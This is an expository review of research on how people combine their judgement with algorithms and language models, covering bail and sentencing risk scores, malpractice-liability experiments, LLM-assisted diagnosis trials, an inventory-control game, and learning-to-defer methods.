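A defendant whom a judge releases before trial may fail to appear in court or commit a new crime, which researchers call *pretrial misconduct*. If the judge detains him, nobody learns whether he would have done either. Researchers therefore face a *selective labels problem*, because the decisions they want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can observe.

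Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them (20 percent) commit misconduct. An algorithm that released the same number would choose the 800 with the lowest risk scores. The judge and the algorithm agree on releasing 700 people, of whom 130 commit misconduct. Of the 100 people only the judge would release, 30 commit misconduct. But the judge jails the 100 people only the algorithm would release. If none of them would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's rate would be 130 in 800, or 16 percent. If all of them would have, it would be 29 percent. The court's records therefore don't show whether the judge did better or worse than the algorithm.

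Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, get round this problem by comparing judges who release different shares of defendants. Where courts assign cases more or less at random, all judges see a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that three judges release 70, 80 and 90 percent of the defendants below a certain risk score, and that 15, 16 and 17 percent of those they release commit misconduct. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone below that score gives 18 percent, which is an estimate of the misconduct rate if the algorithm decided. In the example, 144 of the 800 people released by the algorithm would commit misconduct, compared with 160 of the 800 released by the judge. So about 14 of the 100 people whom only the judge detained would have committed misconduct, compared with 30 of the 100 whom only the judge released.

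Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate avoids counting leniency as an error. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she wants to release more people will have the same misconduct rate as an algorithm that releases that many. Her rate will be lower only if she predicts misconduct better than the algorithm does. The extended line is the weak point of this comparison because it describes a judge who may not exist. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of drawing it, including one that gives only upper and lower limits, and got similar results.

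Researchers can also decide at random which cases come with the algorithm's advice, as Kosuke Imai and colleagues did in a pretrial study. They can then fairly compare decisions made with and without the advice. But the judge still chooses whom to release, so researchers must make assumptions about what the people in jail would have done if released.

### Bail judges who overrode their algorithm

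Angelova and colleagues studied pretrial release decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where an algorithm recommended release or detention and judges often decided otherwise. On average, the judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants. Nearly 70 percent would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

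The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The study doesn't measure whether the algorithm improved these judges' decisions, because it doesn't show how they would have decided without it. A court could therefore be right to keep the algorithm even if most of its judges use it badly.

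The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar records. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used contextual information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone, without anything the judges had learned in the courtroom. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, which suggests that the extra information helped them. The other judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so whatever influenced them beyond the recorded facts made their decisions less accurate.

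In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources when deciding whether to require cash bail, while the less successful judges said they gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The less successful judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated events. After someone else was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more defendants who appeared to be low-risk, with no detectable change in misconduct.

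The judges who overrode the algorithm successfully were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court therefore could not easily pick them by their credentials. To limit overrides to such judges, it would have to compare each judge's results with the algorithm's, which takes many cases and the same statistical correction for missing outcomes.

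### When the score itself is faulty

People may be more useful when an algorithm malfunctions than when it works as intended, as it did in the bail study. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied child-welfare screeners, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the screeners' risk scores wrong, and the screeners departed from those scores more often than from the correct ones.

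Designers hope for this pattern when they keep a person in the loop, and it is more encouraging than the heart-sound experiment, in which few physicians noticed that the AI was failing. The screeners may have done better because they had other information about the family, while the physicians had only a recording they had already judged. The finding shows that experienced staff can distinguish some faulty advice from sound advice, but not that they improved decisions when they overrode correct scores. A screener who is good at catching faults could still do harm when the algorithm is working properly.

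### Risk scores in Virginia's courts

Sentencing is harder to evaluate than bail because a sentence has more purposes. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct, but a sentence is also supposed to punish and perhaps to rehabilitate. In 2002 Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no record of violence. The state wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, so its sentencing commission set a cut-off that selected the 25 percent with the lowest risk. Judges received a form with a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment for these people, such as probation or, for those facing prison, a shorter stay in jail.

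Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the algorithm's cut-off with those just above it, two groups that should be alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges clearly noticed the recommendation, but they followed it in only 44 percent of cases.

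Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after 2002 for eligible offenders and for offenders the score didn't cover. The score did not detectably change the share of eligible offenders who went to jail or prison. Judges had become more lenient when the box was ticked but harsher when it was empty, although the state had not meant an empty box as advice to be harsh.

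Reoffending did not fall either. In Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023), which gives results for about 64,600 convictions, the score raised the share of offenders convicted of another felony within three years by an estimated 0.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.2 to 1.8). A useful reduction is therefore very unlikely.

Part of the explanation is that the score was not very accurate. Its AUC was 0.58, and guessing would give 0.5. Stevenson and Doleac built a more complex algorithm with more data, but its AUC was only 0.59. They suggest that offenders in this group are too alike for anyone to predict well which of them will reoffend.

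Judges also resisted the score's use of youth as one of its main factors. Being under 30 added 13 points, while having been in jail or prison five or more times as an adult added only 9. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable. Among defendants with the same judge, the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter.

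The score still made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences 12 percent longer, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that these increases would have been 15 points and 53 percent if judges had followed every recommendation.

### A mistake or another aim

If the only aim is to prevent crime, leniency toward young defendants is a mistake, because they are especially likely to reoffend if kept out of prison. But a judge can accept that prediction and still believe that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier researchers may have counted such choices as prediction errors, and so overestimated how much algorithms could improve on judges' decisions.

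In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the risk score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants. The effect on incarceration depends on how "strictly following" is defined. In one simulation in the appendix, every low-risk defendant goes free, and the incarceration rate falls by 19 percentage points. In another, the rate rises by 5 points. In that simulation, low-risk defendants go free if the guidelines recommend jail and get a year in jail if the guidelines recommend prison, while high-risk defendants get the average sentence that judges gave to people with the same score and recommended sentence.

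Researchers can test whether a judge's inaccurate overrides served some aim other than accuracy. The bail judges were told to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found that their overrides did similarly badly across defendants of different races, ages and levels of education, so leniency towards one of these groups cannot explain the result. A judge acting on a principle should also apply it consistently, as Virginia's judges did in being lenient to the young. Detaining low-risk people because of a stranger's crime serves no obvious principle.

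However, a consistent pattern is not enough to justify an override, since prejudice can also be consistent. Someone still has to decide whether judges should pursue the aim behind the pattern, and measuring accuracy cannot answer that question.

A risk score may also change which aim a judge pursues in sentencing. Palo Alto University's *The Role of Risk Assessment Instruments and Algorithms in Criminal Justice Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges sentenced either a poor defendant or an affluent one. Without risk information, the probability of incarceration was 46 percent for the poor defendant and 60 percent for the affluent one. With risk information, poverty made incarceration more likely. The researchers suggest that judges at first treated poverty as a reason to blame the defendant less, and that the score led them to treat it as a sign of danger. If so, a legislature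 that introduces a risk score to make sentencing more accurate may also change the purpose of sentencing.

### The same score, a different decision

Virginia's judges departed from the scores differently for Black defendants, who received sentences about 27 percent longer than other defendants with the same score. Some of this gap reflects differences in their offences and criminal records, which affect the sentence the guidelines recommend. The gap was 15 percent among defendants who also had the same recommended sentence, and 12 percent among those who had the same judge as well.

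Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that introducing the score had widened racial gaps across the state, but they could not rule out a moderate increase. The gaps grew in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were also harsher to them than to white defendants with the same score.

Judges in Kentucky's bail courts already saw risk scores before June 2011, when they also began receiving recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off (*Algorithmic Help*, Plausibly Exogenous, 2023). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2023) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendations from that of the scores. The recommendations encouraged leniency, but judges departed from them more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. As a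 result, the recommendations widened the racial gap in lenient bail among people with identical scores.

Such a gap can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose a judge in one county follows 80 percent of lenient recommendations and a judge in another follows 40 percent. The first judge sees 90 white and 10 Black defendants with lenient recommendations, and the second sees 50 of each. Overall, white defendants get the recommended leniency 66 percent of the time and Black defendants 47 percent. Albright found that adherence did vary between judges. But differences between judges explain little of the gap in Virginia, where most of it remained among defendants with the same judge.

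Training judges to treat similar defendants alike would not help in the two-county example, where the state would need to persuade the second judge to follow more of the recommendations. Early results also may not last. Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that Kentucky judges returned to their previous habits, and that more than half of the initial benefit of the state's risk tool had disappeared by the beginning of 2016.

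### Who takes the blame

The Kentucky recommendations added no information about risk, because judges already had the scores. Yet Albright found that they increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off. The likely reason is that judges expect more trouble for releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime than for detaining someone who would not have committed one. A recommendation to be lenient reduces the risk to the judge, who can point to it if the decision goes wrong.

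Stevenson and Doleac offer the same explanation for a result in Virginia, where sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after the state introduced a separate score for sex offenders. This was odd because the score could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Several judges told the researchers that a low score made it easier to defend a lenient sentence. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the pattern of sentences and from interviews and did not test it directly.

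Fear of blame can also make judges follow an algorithm's harsher advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, bail judges on the ballot became much more likely to detain high-risk defendants, as the algorithm recommended. Their detention rates returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. A researcher who measured only how often the judges followed the algorithm would have mistaken the change for an improvement.

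Doctors have to consider lawsuits rather than elections. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, which they published in the journal *NEJM AI*. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives more of the design. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed lung cancer. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about an AI that had read the same scan. These are the results for the brain bleed:

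| What the jurors learned about the AI | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and a stated share of its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| It found the bleed | 73% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had been right. In the lung cancer case, 79 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI never fails. Jurors were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate.

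These percentages could change how a doctor treats patients. Suppose the doctor in the emergency department cares only about her legal risk, and sends patients home when she puts the chance of a heart attack below 5 percent and the software agrees. If she discharges a patient against the software's recommendation and he has a heart attack, a jury that behaved like Bernstein's would find against her 73 percent of the time, instead of 50 percent. To keep her legal risk the same, she would have to lower her threshold to about 3.4 percent when the software recommends admission. If she put the risk for the patient with kidney disease at 4 percent, she would admit him, although his risk is below the hospital's threshold for admission. Bernstein warns of such *defensive medicine*, in which doctors order extra scans and tests to protect themselves.

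Lawsuits also involve a biased sample of overrides. When a doctor is right to override the software, the patient is usually healthy and has no reason to sue, so juries mainly see the overrides that went wrong. Jurors cannot know how many other overrides spared patients a needless procedure.

An earlier experiment suggests that the penalty for disagreeing with an AI depends on what it recommends. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults, and Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated it in the United States and Germany. Participants read about a doctor who receives an AI's recommendation for either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the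 treatment harms the patient. Participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. The German physicians' ratings are especially relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
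| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

When the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who rejects it both overrides the AI and departs from normal practice, so the low ratings could be a response to either. The four ratings can be used to roughly separate the two effects. Among the Americans, following the AI raised ratings by an average of about 0.4 points and giving the standard dose raised them by about 0.3. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, the doctor could do only one of these, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Among the German physicians, following the AI raised ratings by 0.5 points and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.2, though the 0.2 could be due to chance.

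All of these ratings are above the middle of the scale, so they don't show how often a doctor would lose a case. Participants in both sets of experiments judged short written stories, without lawyers to question the AI's reliability, and Bettelheim notes that there are few real precedents. But the two teams asked different questions about different diseases, and both found that a doctor looks worse for rejecting an AI's advice when that advice was conventional or turned out to be right.

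A doctor's lawyers can tell the jury how often the AI is wrong. Bettelheim reports that in further work by Bernstein's team, jurors thought better of the doctor for double-checking the AI's results, though doctors may not have time to do this. The American Medical Association wants legislation that would protect doctors from liability when an AI product harms a patient, and would require the makers of such products to carry insurance and disclose how well they perform. That protection would help a doctor who followed bad advice, but it would not obviously help one who rejected good advice, as the radiologist did in Bernstein's experiments.

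## Conversation with language models

The doctor in the emergency department can only follow or override the number that the risk software gives her. She could tell a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, about the patient's kidney disease and ask how that changes the risk. She could also ask what else might explain the blood marker, or point out a mistake and see whether the answer changes. Most of the experiments described so far used one-way advice, so their poor results might not carry over to a system that people can question.

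With a language model, the doctor can type in a fact that the risk software lacks and let the model work out the consequences, instead of weighing the fact against a risk score herself. But the risk software takes its data from the patient's record, while the model may have only what she types, and she won't type a fact that she doesn't realise matters. She must then judge an answer that is fluent and gives reasons whether or not it is right.

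In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, pairs of people and generative AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Results from individual experiments with conversation range from clear synergy to people doing worse than they would have with a search engine.

### Two kinds of ability

The most favourable evidence comes from Riedl and Weidmann, who analysed an experiment called ChatBench. Its 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, and earned ten cents per correct answer. The chatbot ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. Both date from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced them.

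In Riedl and Weidmann's study, people alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o alone 71 percent and Llama alone 39 percent. They estimate that people gained 24 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama, so both kinds of pair achieved synergy. The gap between the models shrank from 32 points when they were tested alone to about six when people used them.

To separate skill at the questions from skill at using the AI, Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two ability scores, one for working alone and one for working with the AI. Each question likewise has two difficulty scores. The probability of a correct answer is

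1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. About five people answered each question alone and 15 answered it with AI, which lets the model distinguish a hard question from a weak participant. The version with two ability scores was clearly better than the version with one at predicting answers that the researchers had held back, which suggests that something besides skill at the questions also matters.

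The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI was 0.34, so solo ability accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in ability with AI. But that estimate relies on very few solo answers per person. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to 41 percent. Skill at working with AI seems to be real, but it may overlap with ordinary competence more than the 12 percent figure suggests.

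Riedl and Weidmann think this skill partly consists of working out what the AI knows. They had language models rate participants' messages for signs of *theory of mind*, meaning that the writer considered the AI's knowledge and fitted the message to it. People with higher ratings did better with the AI and got better responses from it, but did not do detectably better alone. The AI also gave a participant better responses on questions where that participant's rating was higher than usual. However, theory of mind is hard to measure in these messages, and individual human raters barely agreed about it. A clear and complete question might also earn a high rating and a good response even if its writer never thought about what the AI knew. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that they have not shown a causal effect.

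### Questions the AI could not answer

The main reason to think that conversation differs from one-way advice comes from cases where the AI is wrong. In the Bansal data, one-way advice left people worse off on every question the AI got wrong, but in ChatBench people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The gain was 0.80 units on the ability scale, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of being right to 69 percent. People may have spotted a bad step and asked the model to redo it, or found something useful in an answer that was wrong overall.

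Alternatively, some participants may simply have copied a correct answer from the chat, even though the model had failed the same question in the solo test. A model that fails a question as researchers word it may succeed when a participant words it differently, especially if the model then writes out its working.

The synergy with GPT-4o is fragile for the same reason. Kong and colleagues, whose data probably come from the same experiment, found that GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the people using it. Adding Riedl and Weidmann's estimated gain to people's solo score gives the pairs a score of about 80 percent. The synergy would disappear if better prompting raised GPT-4o's solo score by only nine points. The result for Llama is less fragile, because its solo score would have to rise from 39 percent to more than 70.

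### Doctors who had GPT-4 to hand

Doctors gained much less from conversation with GPT-4 in a trial from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual reference sources. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and next steps. Graders who did not know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the answers.

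The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, and the estimated difference of 2 points could easily be chance (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so these scores are mainly of historical interest, but it still matters why doctors did hardly any better with access to a model that outscored them.

The doctors and the researchers used GPT-4 differently. The researchers refined their instructions over several attempts and gave the model each case in full. The doctors had no training in using it, and according to *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*, they often typed short questions, as they would into a search engine. They also often dismissed valid suggestions. These explanations are plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not test them. The scoring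 may also have contributed, because missing evidence earned no points, which would have hurt doctors under time pressure more than a program that fills in every box in seconds.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, but had 70 other doctors paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4, so that the model received all the facts. Doctors who saw the model's analysis before answering scored 85 percent. Those who answered first scored 75 percent on their own and 82 percent after consulting it. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main results and 90 percent in the paper's summary, not significantly more than either group. The result was augmentation without synergy, but the doctors came much closer to the AI's score than those in the earlier trial.

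The improvement did not depend on much conversation. The doctors could question the AI after reading its analysis, but 14 of the 43 who had answered before seeing it asked nothing, and all 14 still changed some of their answers. Overall scores did not differ significantly between doctors who answered first and those who saw the AI's analysis first, but the second group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

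Conversation also created a new source of overlap between the doctor's judgement and the AI's. Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but judging by the transcripts, those answers seem to have influenced its analysis anyway. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may be counting her own opinion twice.

### Patients who left things out

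People without medical training have more trouble supplying the right facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 British adults to imagine themselves in medical scenarios written by doctors. They chose among five kinds of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

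The models alone chose the right kind of care 56 percent of the time. People using them managed at most 44 percent, about the same as the control group. The conversations show where the relevant conditions went missing:

| | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full description | 95% |
| Model during conversations with participants | 69% |
| Participants' final answers | less than 34.5% |

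The figures for the models are averages of the three. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using language models. If a third of the people using a model named one, about 47 percent of the control group did.

Some of the loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later. Wording also mattered. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

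An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 percent were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. People usually ask a chatbot about their symptoms because they can't tell, as a doctor often can, which of two suggested diagnoses fits better.

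The 95 percent figure somewhat overstates the models' ability. The models read descriptions that doctors had written to make the correct course of action clear, and an answer counted as right if it named any relevant condition, which favors long lists. The participants using the models were paid £2.25 to describe illnesses they did not have. None of this explains why they did worse than the control group, which had the same descriptions and payment.

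Developers might look for such problems before releasing a product by having another language model play the patient. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 percent of cases. The models had reached 95 percent on their own, and the simulation revealed only about half of the drop from that figure that occurred with real people. The simulated patients' results also did not predict which situations real people found difficult.

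### What newer clinical studies find

On average, language models slightly improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies of 498 doctors and found an average standardised improvement (*g*) of 0.20. Their update, summarised in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and puts the improvement at 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). At that effect size, a doctor with a language model would outscore one without it about 56 percent of the time.

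The analysis doesn't include results for the model working alone, so it measures only augmentation. Most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings. The average has barely changed as the number of studies has nearly tripled, but it combines results from old and new models, so it cannot show how much the newest ones help.

The ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model designed for medicine and cleared by European regulators for medical use. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three difficult rheumatic cases, first unaided and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual sources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) report the results.

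| | Prof. Valmed | Usual sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three, after | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Seconds per case | 94 | 206 |

The 10-point difference in the third row could be chance (p = 0.291). Prof. Valmed alone also gave the correct leading diagnosis 33.3 percent of the time, so the doctors were not wasting advice from a much more accurate system. They saved time, but they were overconfident at the start and became more so. Before they used Prof. Valmed, their average confidence was 39 percent and 22 percent of their leading diagnoses were correct. Afterwards, the figures were 57 percent and 33 percent. Three cases are too few to say much about rheumatology in general, and about three-quarters of the participants were not specialists in it.

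Without the control group, the rise from 22 to 33 percent would have looked like a benefit of the AI. The same doubt applies to *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model than those in the older trials. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent among mid-career doctors and from 59 to 83 percent among senior ones. A second look at the cases may account for part of these gains but is unlikely to account for all of them. The doctors also only read the model's suggestions and did not converse with it.

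Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, did find synergy. Medical students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional sources and the model alone. They spent 505 seconds on a case, compared with 287 for the other students, whereas the ALLIANCE doctors with Prof. Valmed took less than half as long as their colleagues. Perhaps the students used the extra time to test the model's suggestions, but the two trials differed in participants and tools, so the contrast in time is only weak evidence for this.

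### Ordering stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, found synergy in a business task where a manager must decide in each period how much of a product to order. Unsold stock costs money to store, and customers do not come back for an item that was out of stock. Deliveries take time, and some never arrive. A standard formula can recommend an order from past demand, but it assumes that future demand will follow much the same pattern. A language model given the formula's recommendation can also use the product and the date, for example to predict that swimwear will sell in summer.

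In a classroom experiment, 69 people played three games based on real sales data, each under a different arrangement. Baek and colleagues scored the players on profit.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula advises, language model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula advises, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula and language model advise, person decides | 0.534 |
| Language model decides, person can give written guidance every four periods | 0.464 |

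People who saw the language model's recommendation and reasoning before deciding for themselves did better on average than the model alone and better than people with only the formula. This could happen even if nobody beat both the model and what they would have done without it, because weak players could copy the model while strong ones ignored it. Baek and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest share of people who must have beaten both. Suppose 70 percent of people with the model earn more than the model does alone, but only 30 percent of people without it do. Then at least 40 percent of people must do better with the model than either they or the model would do alone. In the actual data, this minimum was between 30 and 60 percent, depending on the game.

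The arrangement closest to a conversation, in which people could only send the model written guidance, scored no better than the model alone (0.464 against 0.482). The successful arrangement was a form of one-way advice with reasons, which has often failed elsewhere.

People helped by noticing when the model was wrong about the situation, for example when it treated a lost order as still on its way. Suppose a shipment of 100 units is long overdue. A model that still counts it as incoming stock will order too little, and the shelf will stay empty. A person who notices the missing delivery can place a larger order straight away, but someone who can only give the model periodic guidance may have to wait several periods and then rely on the model to follow it.

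### What the AI alone was given

Success seems to depend on the AI having the relevant facts and the person having some way to recognise a wrong answer. These two conditions fit the results better than the ability to ask questions, which does not separate the successes from the failures. The inventory game met both conditions, because the model received the game's data automatically and players could see when a delivery was overdue. In ChatBench, participants had the whole question in writing and could check some of the steps in a calculation. Bean and colleagues' participants often lacked both. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors gained when the model received the complete case, even though many hardly talked to it.

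Part of the contrast also comes from how researchers measured the AI alone. In the inventory experiment, the model had the same information with or without a person, so the comparison is fair. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had already examined the patient, picked out the findings and summarised them, and the researchers had refined the model's instructions. The model's score of 92 percent therefore depended partly on skilled human help. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not justify letting a model diagnose patients without a doctor, partly because someone still has to interview the patient and gather the facts.

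Synergy is harder to find when the baseline is a model working alone with careful instructions. That baseline is still fair if a hospital could build the instructions into its software and send the model the full record, but it is misleading for patients at home, who have no doctor's summary to paste.

Researchers can separate models' poorer performance in conversation from people's failure to use their suggestions by scoring what the model said as well as the participants' final answers, as Bean and colleagues did. Models given the full description and working alone were about 60 points better at naming a relevant condition than the people using them. About 26 points of that gap arose because the models did worse in conversation than with the full description, and at least 34 because people left the relevant condition out of their final answers. Better questions from the model might recover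 much of the first loss, but the second would remain unless people also became better at choosing among its suggestions.

Newer systems may gather more of the facts themselves. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes a system that diagnoses patients step by step and is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Such a system could ask about a missing symptom before reaching a diagnosis. But that accuracy is for the AI alone, and Bean and colleagues' participants did badly with models that were right 95 percent of the time.

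## Dividing cases or tasks between person and machine

Most of the experiments so far tested *assistance*, in which the person and the algorithm work on the same case and the person usually makes the final decision. *Delegation* instead assigns a whole case or subtask to one of them alone. In the emergency department, the software might discharge the patients with the lowest risk and leave the others to the doctor, without showing her a score. She could no longer accept its wrong answers or override its right ones, but somebody would have to decide in advance which patients she sees.

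Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* describes three ways to divide work between AI and radiologists, proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard researcher in medical AI, and the cardiologist Eric Topol. An AI could gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, draft the report afterwards, or handle some scans alone and leave others to radiologists. The best evidence concerns the last arrangement, which divides cases rather than subtasks.

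### Learning which cases to hand over

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argue that automating a task includes choosing which cases to automate. They studied photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect damage from diabetes. Doctors erred on about 5.5 percent of cases and an algorithm on about 4 percent. Giving some photographs to the algorithm and the rest to doctors lowered the overall error rate to about 3.5 percent.

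Dividing the photographs between the algorithm and doctors helped partly because the algorithm's errors were concentrated. The algorithm made no errors on about 40 percent of the photographs and many on a small group, which could go to doctors. Automating the easy photographs also freed doctors' time, so several could look at each hard one. Some of the improvement therefore came from second opinions, which a hospital could also get by hiring more doctors.

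A system could simply hand over every case on which the algorithm is unsure, but that ignores whether the person would do any better. *Learning to defer* takes both into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train one component to answer and another to decide whether to hand the case to an expert. The ideal rule hands over a case when

P(person right | case) ≥ P(machine right | case)

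If the machine has a 70 percent chance of being right about a scan and radiologists are right about 80 percent of similar scans, the scan goes to a radiologist. If the figures are 60 and 55 percent, the machine classifies the scan despite its low confidence.

To learn this rule, the system needs past cases with both the correct answer and the person's answer. Most data sets lack the person's answers, but a system may not need many. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that, in tests with simulated experts, 50 answers per expert gave results close to those with full data. Correct answers can be harder to obtain, since a bail court never learns what the people it detained would have done if released. Cases with both answers form the kind of joint record that the theorem about fixed rules for combining predictions leaves out.

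When a whole case is handed to a person, that person decides without the machine's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of software that analyses a patient's vital signs and a doctor who hears the patient's history. Either one deciding alone would lack the other's evidence, so a system that combined both could outperform any division of cases between them, but only if a person or formula combined the evidence well.

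### When automating beats assisting

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, offer a way to choose between automation and assistance without a theory of how people think. An AI gives a calibrated probability x that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. They define V(x) as the chance that a person who sees x then answers correctly. Without a person, the AI would answer yes if x is above 50 percent and no if it is below, and would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Automating is therefore more accurate than assisting wherever

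V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

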